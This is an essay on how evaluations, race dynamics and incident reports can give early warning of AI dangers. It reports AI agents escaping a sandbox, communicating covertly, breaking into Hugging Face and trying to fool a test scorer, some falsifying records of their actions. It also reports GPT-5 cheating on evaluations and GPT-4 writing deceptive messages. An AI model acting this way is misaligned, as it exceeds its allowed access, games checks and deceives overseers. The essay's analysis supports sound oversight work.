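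Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the basic model. An owner can develop the land now or preserve it, and will face the same choice again in the next period if it is still wild. Development is irreversible. Nobody knows yet how much people will benefit later from development or preservation, but they will find out before the second choice. Write B₂(0, θ) for the later benefit if the land stays wild and B₂(1, θ) if someone has developed it. For an owner who preserves the land now, the quasi-option value is

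E[ max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)} ] − max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }.

The first term is the expected later benefit if the owner learns the truth before choosing. The second is the expected later benefit if the owner must make the later choice now, based on average expectations. The difference between them is Howard's formula again, applied to an owner who has already decided to wait, and it is never negative for the same reason.

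A decision to publish a model's weights fits this structure well, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that publishing now instead of next year brings an extra benefit of 5. After that, open weights have an 80% chance of bringing a net benefit of 30 and a 20% chance of doing a net harm of 80.

If the developer publishes now, the expected result is 5 + 24 − 16 = 13. If it waits a year, learns nothing and then publishes, the result is 8. If it waits, finds out which case is true and publishes only in the good one, the result is 24. The quasi-option value is 24 − 8 = 16, so the developer should wait unless the immediate benefit is more than 16.

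The developer gains this without any safeguard, because in the bad case it doesn't publish. Testing doesn't need to be perfect either. Even with the flawed detector described earlier, waiting has an expected result of 16.8, which is better than publishing now.

The full value of the information is 11 rather than 16, because a developer that expected to learn nothing would publish immediately and get 13, not wait and get 8. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed more generally that the two quantities are distinct. In Fisher's account, postponing a project has value only because the decision-maker will learn something, and learning has value only because the decision-maker can still change course. People who appeal to "option value" in an argument about AI should therefore avoid counting the same benefit twice, once for the delay and once for the tests.

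Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as reducing the benefits of going ahead, which people must still weigh against the costs. If publishing now brought an immediate benefit of 20, the developer in the example should publish, even though it might regret this later.

### Does waiting teach anyone anything?

The argument for waiting assumes that people learn while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning, because the information does not come from the development itself. For example, a biologist can study the medicinal properties of wild plants while the forest is standing. Under dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. If only development can reveal its consequences, the case for at least some development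 is stronger.

Economists partly disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI while still learning about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that the conclusion depends on how regulators learn. Learning about harms from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because people can then discover the harms and react to them sooner.

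Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can test whether it will explain how to grow a virus, but can't easily find out how millions of people will change their habits once they have a chatbot to confide in. Gans's argument is therefore stronger for harms that build up through ordinary use than for a pandemic, where even one bad surprise could do unacceptable harm.

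Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to learn something. If a few exploratory wells are enough, nobody has to drill the whole coast. Similarly, a developer can offer a model on its own servers, watch what happens, and withdraw it if necessary. In the example with the weights, suppose that a year of such limited release earns 4 of the immediate 5 and reveals whether open weights would be harmful. The expected result is then 4 + 24 = 28, which is better than publishing now or keeping the model in the laboratory. The need to learn from real use is therefore a good argument for a limited release, but not for publishing the weights.

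Restrictions can be irreversible too. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on economic policy, points out that the costs of a policy may be as hard to recover as the benefits it protects. Fishing fleets are a standard example, because their owners cannot easily convert them to another use. A government that built an expensive inspection system for AI chips could not get all its money back if the danger proved imaginary, and a country that paused alone might never regain its lead. Quasi-option value can therefore support postponing heavy rules, as in radical optionality. Someone who uses it to argue for waiting has to say which mistake would be harder to undo.

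The developer must also control the choice. If a rival will publish equally capable weights next month, the harm of 80 may happen anyway, and a developer that waits loses its immediate benefit and keeps no useful option open. The calculations so far assume that nobody else reacts to the decision or makes it first.

### When more information makes things worse

Blackwell's theorem concerns a single decision-maker. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) considers a statistician who observes the outcome of an experiment and then chooses an action. One experiment is more informative than another if the statistician can do at least as well with it in every such decision. The experiment does not change the truth the statistician is trying to learn, but a competitor may well respond to what others have learned.

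In games with several players, there is in general no such ranking. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, explain that more information can shift the equilibrium in a way that helps or hurts a player. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Better-informed players may thus end up in an equilibrium that is worse for some or even all of them.

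The recipients of a warning do better when their interests coincide. *Positive value of information in games* identifies a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information and a single outcome is best for all players. Two hospitals that learn of the same flaw in their software are in roughly this position, but two companies racing to build the most powerful AI are not.

Hirshleifer gave an early example of the problem from economics. Everyone will harvest the same amount of corn next year, 200 units with 60% probability and 80 units otherwise. People can trade claims to next year's corn but cannot change what they plant. If one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good, they can sell their claims to corn in a bad year, which only they know to be worthless, and buy more claims to corn in a good year, ending up with about 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns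 the same thing, prices change but each person still has 200 units, so the forecast is worth nothing to the community.

A warning can even do more harm than good. If two farmers know that one of their crops will fail, and each is equally likely to be the one who loses it, both would gladly agree to share whatever they harvest. But if a forecaster announces whose crop will fail before they make the agreement, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign. Hirshleifer shows that a community of cautious people in this position would pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they had finished trading. This conclusion is weaker when people can use the forecast to choose a better crop to plant.

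AI companies might likewise find it easier to agree on a joint speed limit for AI development before they know which of them it would hold back most. This is a reason to negotiate early, even if detection is still poor, rather than wait for tests to show exactly who is ahead.

Information also has a private value that can differ greatly from its value to the public. An investor who learned early that regulators were about to withdraw a model could sell shares in its developer at a profit without making anyone safer. Companies and investors may pay for tests of AI capabilities mainly to learn which company is ahead, so their willingness to pay is weak evidence that the tests protect the public.

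### Knowing who is ahead in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works well and a 30% chance of disaster.

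The teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than carelessness, but when µ is small, a team can gain a great deal by being careless.

The researchers then compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

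| Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the middle row, a team that knows nothing about either team's capabilities has an even chance of winning, and the extra chance it would gain by being less careful does not justify the extra danger. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weaker ones take less care to make up for what they lack. When each team also knows the other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between them. A leader that is far ahead can be safe without losing its lead, but one that is only slightly ahead has to give up most of its safety to stay in front.

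Full information can be safer than partial information. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when every team knows everyone's. The chance is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, and so to reach an agreement that would take them out of the race.

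The result is a reason for caution about one kind of detection, which is finding out who is winning the race. The model assumes that the teams already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, but governments want capability evaluations partly because companies do not know this. If a test convinced two rivals that their next AI systems were more dangerous than they had thought, both might slow down. The model does not include this benefit, or a regulator that could use the test results to stop the race.

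When a published test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of skill at AI research, the public can learn of a risk and rivals can learn that they have fallen behind. Companies can no longer be kept completely ignorant of where they stand, because they know a good deal about their own models and can try the ones their competitors sell. They know less about competitors' unreleased models, and publishing results for those may do the most to intensify a race.

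A government can reduce this problem by requiring companies to give it the detailed results and publishing only what outsiders need to protect themselves. It could also let each company verify that the others are keeping to a shared limit without learning how capable the others' unreleased models are. But independent researchers could not check the government's conclusions, and the public would have less evidence to use in pressing an official who had failed to act on a warning.

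## How early capability tests can warn

A warning is useful only if people can still act on it. Capability evaluations should give the earliest notice of what a particular model can do, because a developer can run them before anyone outside the company has used the model. But testers may notice a dangerous ability late, and if they find none, it is hard to tell whether the model is harmless or was badly tested.

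### From a test to a decision

By 2023, developers were testing models for bias, toxic language and truthfulness. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed adding tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of this testing had already begun. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside team examined whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help. As part of that work, the team had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

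Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and want developers to test both. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous when its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful aims of its own. Testers can therefore warn about an ability without first showing that anyone plans to use it.

Researchers design a capability test by starting with a threat and choosing a safe task that needs similar skills, as in Karnofsky's weapons example. Google DeepMind, for instance, tested manipulation with a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

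Testers then try to get the model's best performance by rewording their instructions, giving it software tools or training it further. This step, called elicitation, can make a large difference. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Finally, the testers score the model and compare the result with a level that they or the developer set in advance, which may be a tripwire.

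Test results should influence whether a developer trains a model, how it releases the model, whom it informs and how tightly it guards the weights. Testing starts before the new model exists, on smaller or older models that may show early signs of trouble, and continues at intervals during training. If a result is worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the training run. It can then look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. After training, the developer gives a few people access and lets in more as evidence of safety builds up. It keeps testing after release because users discover new ways to use the model and the developer may update it.

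In this plan, the developer produces much of the evidence and makes most of the decisions. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or a regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs. They also advise companies not to promise customers or investors a release date for a model, which is sensible because a company with a deadline has a strong reason to explain away a bad result.

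### How far a model gets before anyone notices

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a mathematical model of how late testers are likely to detect danger. They assume that danger lies on a single scale, y, and that testers can order their tests by the severity of the danger each can reveal. Nobody can see an AI system's true level, yₜ, so testers estimate it as the highest level that any test has shown.

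The quality of the tests at each level is the sensitivity rate, r(y). Over a very short stretch of the scale, of length du, the chance that the tests catch the system is r(u) du. Testers fail to notice that a system has passed a threshold y* only if they miss it on every stretch between y* and yₜ. Multiplying all those small chances of a miss gives

chance of having noticed = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to yₜ.

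If the rate is a constant k and the system is d units past the threshold, this becomes 1 − exp(−kd).

| Sensitivity rate (k) | 1 unit past the threshold | 2 units past | 4 units past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% | over 99% |

A system that has only just reached the threshold cannot set off the alarm. If the tests continue up the scale at the same rate, testers notice the crossing an average of 1/k units past the threshold, or 2 units when k is 0.5.

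The formula also gives the required safety margin. To have a 95% chance of noticing before a system becomes dangerous, testers with k = 0.5 must set the alarm about 6 units below the dangerous level, while testers with k = 2 need a margin of 1.5 units.

Running the same tests again doesn't help, because in the model repeated tests give the same results. Testers learn something new only from tests at levels that have just come within the latest system's reach. Gaps in testing above the threshold therefore raise the chance that testers never notice the crossing. In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a rate of k = 0.5 throughout, that chance is just under 10%. If testers run short of money and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, it rises to about 40%.

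Faster progress can shorten the lag and still leave people worse off. Suppose k is 0.5 and AI advances one unit a year, so that testers notice a crossing two years late on average. If AI advances two units a year, equally good tests reduce the average delay to one year. But AI is still two units past the threshold on average when testers notice, and each further unit now takes six months instead of a year.

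The tests may get worse as progress speeds up, because people need time to build them. If testers can produce only a fixed number a year and the speed of progress doubles, the same number of tests has to cover twice as much progress, and k falls to 0.25. The average lag is then two years again, but AI gets four units past the threshold in that time instead of two.

These figures are illustrative. Bova and colleagues left out false alarms, did not estimate r(y) for any real set of tests, and warned that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

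The units are also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same increase in heat. A safety margin of six units may therefore be large on one part of the scale and tiny on another.

The formula is also too optimistic if tests tend to fail together. It assumes that each stretch of the scale gives an independent chance of detection, but testers who don't know how to prompt a model properly may miss its abilities at every level.

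### Why the tests fall behind

Bova and colleagues identify two main causes of failure: uncertainty about how AI will progress and competition between laboratories.

Testers don't know how dangerous the next system will be, so they can't put all their effort into tests at about that level. They have to guess from earlier estimates, which are usually too low because they count only the danger that tests have already shown. Testers who build tests just above their last estimate fall further behind with each new system. Those who prepare only for a distant threshold can't see AI approaching it, and a government that sees no trend may cut the budget. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two kinds of test. They also find that the longer a government delays building good tests, the more it has to spend, and the faster it has to spend it, to have even a moderate chance of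 detecting the danger.

Competition gives companies a reason to cut time and money spent on testing. In a simulation, generous early funding pays for enough tests to keep estimates of AI capability accurate for a while. When funding falls, AI becomes too capable for the tests to measure accurately, and a large error appears just past the danger threshold. People may be most confident in the tests at that point, because the estimates have been accurate until then.

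If measured danger levels off while spending on new tests is falling, officials should be careful about treating this as good news, because they can't tell whether the danger has stopped growing or testers have stopped detecting the growth. A warning may also have little effect, since staff working to a deadline may dismiss it as a false alarm and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

### When a model fails the test

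In that mathematical model, testers can miss an ability but never report one the AI lacks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that real evaluations have a similar asymmetry. If an AI model finds a software flaw, testers know it can find such flaws, but if it finds none, they may just have prompted it poorly.

A good example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A government that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated a model that was already in use.

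For dangers that come from human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think that if testers can't get a model to do harm, this can in principle be good evidence that attackers couldn't either. The testers only need to be better at it than the attackers, and don't need to find everything the model could do. They have an advantage because a developer can give them a version without safety training and let them train it for the dangerous task. They could probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state, and they lose their advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important abilities or ways to cause harm.

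They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own. Such a system might use abilities that testers failed to bring out, and it could do serious damage inside the company before pre-release testing.

The usual way to warn of a dangerous ability is to test for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear first. This works only if the gap between the two is large enough, because a model may cross a small gap between two rounds of testing. The same risk applies to Anthropic's sixfold margin. There may also be no gap, for example if one improvement in training produces both abilities at once. In that case, more frequent testing would not help.

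Barnett and Thiergart work at MIRI, and their argument suits MIRI's case for a halt. But a failed test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, so "cannot" is too strong if it means that the result is uninformative. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability. If their test would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would reveal the ability only half the time, the chance falls to 11%. To judge how strong the evidence is, testers need to know how often they miss an ability. The jump from 5% to 100% suggests that they can be badly wrong about this.

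Barnett and Thiergart want developers to keep running evaluations. They say a positive result can show the latest point at which people must act, but nobody should count on getting one before a catastrophe. They would set thresholds well below what reliable tests would require, and give outside auditors the same access to models that developers have. They admit they have no adequate answer to what would make AI safe.

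### How testers argue that an ability is missing

Since 2024 testers have tried to support negative findings with more than a low score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two additions to the usual tests. An AI system searched GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the results were misleading and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in its measurements. These checks on the reliability of METR's own tests address part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection. But the method depended on truthful answers from the company METR was assessing, and METR expected that extending it to more capable models would take a lot of work. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that METR (2026) raised in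 reviewing a later Anthropic report.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

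METR said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to help anyone decide whether to release it.

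Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to July 15, 2026, including some it used only internally. The report shows how much a company now has to argue when it can't prove that a danger is absent. On misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic makes separate claims about hidden abilities, known faults, unknown faults and the chance of stopping any harm. It acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

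METR's review of that part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

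A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities must be rechecked whenever those abilities improve. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the part on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility the public learned of 113 days after July 15. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's companion study of research speed.

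Bova and colleagues describe this kind of lag, although METR had to interpret ambiguous evidence rather than wait for a clear test result. If assessors can say only months later that a model may have crossed an early warning threshold, much of the time to prepare is gone.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

A worrying result on a biology test, like those that led developers to add safeguards in 2025, can overstate how much a model helps. Karnofsky pointed out that a model may be able to answer questions about laboratory work but not guide a novice through it.

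In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial this size can easily miss a moderate effect, however. Suppose researchers let half of the 153 novices use a model, and 10% of the others succeed. If the model doubles the success rate to 20%, the difference will be statistically significant only about 40% of the time. The model would have to raise the success rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a model that doubled the number of people able to make a weapon would be alarming.

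The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people. He added that it had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement. Amodei was defending the company's record against criticism, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was explaining why its safeguards were so strong. Even so, newer models may well give more help than the ones in the trial did.

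A questionnaire can test a model quickly, but the result may be wrong. A laboratory trial gives a better result, but developers have replaced the tested models by the time it is finished. Testers can use both by giving every new model the questionnaire and running the trial on a few of them to learn what the questionnaire scores mean.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that biology tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

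Some jumps in capability look sudden only because of what testers record. Suppose a novice has to get ten laboratory steps right, and a model raises the chance of success at each step from 70% to 90%. The chance of completing all ten then rises from about 3% to 35%. Testers who record only complete successes would see almost none and then a sudden increase, but they could detect the improvement earlier by scoring each step.

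This helps with known weapons, because experts can list the steps. Nobody has a complete list for a novel weapon, so testers can't be sure they are scoring the right things. Mowshowitz's doubt is therefore most convincing for the higher threshold, which is the one Anthropic was judging. A government that shares the doubt could lower that threshold or strengthen defences, such as DNA screening, that don't depend on the test.

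### Time horizons

The best-known measure of general progress in AI is METR's "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes.

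*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. METR's earlier estimate of a seven-month doubling time, cited in *METR Time Horizons*, implied just over threefold growth a year. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

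Kinniment and colleagues also found that these abilities were getting harder to measure. According to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so they became too short to measure the best models. Longer tasks need longer human trials. Having three people each attempt 40 tasks of 27 hours each would take 3,240 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's working time. If horizons grow tenfold in the next year, an equivalent set of tasks would take 16 years of working time. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay measuring a model until some time after its release, or prevent it entirely.

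The measurements are imprecise too. METR (2026) examined errors in its estimates of how long people take on each task. Correcting for them might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Such errors are less serious for an early warning than they sound. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model whose true horizon is 60% shorter than reported is less than five months behind its reported level. A government that needs years to hire staff and pass laws should probably make the same preparations either way.

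A 27-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour involved, but people can also misread it as meaning that a model can work alone for 27 hours. One of the original researchers corrected this misreading in a January post published by METR (2026). The researcher also thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

A more serious doubt is whether progress on these tasks extends to other kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did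 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time-horizon estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam derived the estimates from a different index of AI ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But a gap that large suggests officials shouldn't use time horizons to predict when companies will automate whole jobs.

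How well time horizons warn of a danger depends on the kind of work involved. Hacking is close to what METR measures because an attack clearly works or fails, so rapidly rising horizons are a good reason to expect models to get better at it. AI research involves plenty of programming, but it also involves choosing which ideas to pursue. A rising horizon may show that models are getting much better at carrying out experiments, while testers still lack a good way to measure whether models can choose the right ones.

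## What incident reports reveal and what they miss

Capability tests mostly reveal the dangers testers think to look for. Incident reports can reveal others, but they usually come later than a good test result would, and only if somebody notices the event and tells people who can act on it.

### How an event becomes a lesson

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, sends a patient's medical records to the wrong hospital. Several things have to happen before other companies can learn from the mistake:

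1. Someone notices it. This may be the hospital that received the records rather than the company that runs the agent.
2. The company decides whether the event crosses the law's threshold for reporting.
3. If it does, the company sends a report before the deadline, which usually runs from the day it discovered the event, not the day the event happened.
4. The report reaches an office with enough staff to read it and enough authority to respond.
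5. Investigators work out why the agent made the mistake.
6. The company fixes the cause, someone checks the fix, and other companies with similar agents hear about it.

If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 26% of events get through all six.

People also want different things from the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses including preventing repeat incidents, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. An insurer mainly needs to know how often something goes wrong, while an engineer needs a record of what the agent did. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compared existing reporting forms and found that they collect quite different information, partly because nobody has settled what the reports are for.

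### Databases built from the news

The oldest way to collect AI incidents is from press reports. The AI Incident Database does this and also accepts submissions from the public. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. The OECD runs a similar monitor that scans reputable news media. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused harm.

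These databases don't need a company's cooperation, so they can record events that the company would rather hide. They can also cover any kind of AI in any country. But they depend on what journalists find interesting, and journalists rarely see what happens inside an AI laboratory. News coverage can also be slow. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report.

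### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report can bring out incidents that no journalist would hear about, but only those that fit the law's definition. The table summarises the definitions and deadlines that Sidhu and colleagues describe. New York's deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
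| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours |
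| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They can show that they comply by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which uses the same three deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

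Developers will have to report incidents sooner in New York than they do in California, but the two states cover the same narrow set of events. In both, deception is the only category that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could learn of a danger this way before any incident occurs. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the California State Assembly says they are confidential. Incident reports also go to the state rather than the public.

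### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

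The attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. In its technical report, OpenAI describes what happened next:

- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.
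- On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. The companies then compared other evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI made its role public the next day, writing that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This is true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on itself a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about the attack.

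OpenAI was also partly lucky, because the activity that set off its alert was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

Several OpenAI researchers told METR that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI missed some warnings in the weeks before the break-in and failed to act on others, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

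### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement. California had no reason to expect a similar report. At an August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported.

Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody had suffered harm of that kind. The fourth, deception, is harder to rule out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing hacking. METR later found that some agents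 had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. Even so, an official would have to decide whether this had "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and could reasonably conclude that it had not.

METR published that finding 16 days after the hearing. If the 15-day deadline had applied from July 20, OpenAI would have had to report by August 4, by which time METR's team had made only its first visit. A company may therefore have to decide whether an event is reportable before anyone knows what happened, and a 72-hour deadline makes this harder. One solution is to require a short notice first and a full explanation later, which is roughly how the European Commission's forms work.

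Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed that bill, but its leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53. The definition may not be the law's only weakness. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An office that receives no reports can't easily tell whether any incidents went unreported.

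### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit with access to about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data. They spent six days there and examined about 1,300 records in total, so what they learned depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to extend the visit.

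OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The hacking test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

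Other developers can use this finding immediately by removing impossible tasks from their own tests. Nobody had to know this specific remedy before the incident revealed it. The remedy is only partial, because the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway.

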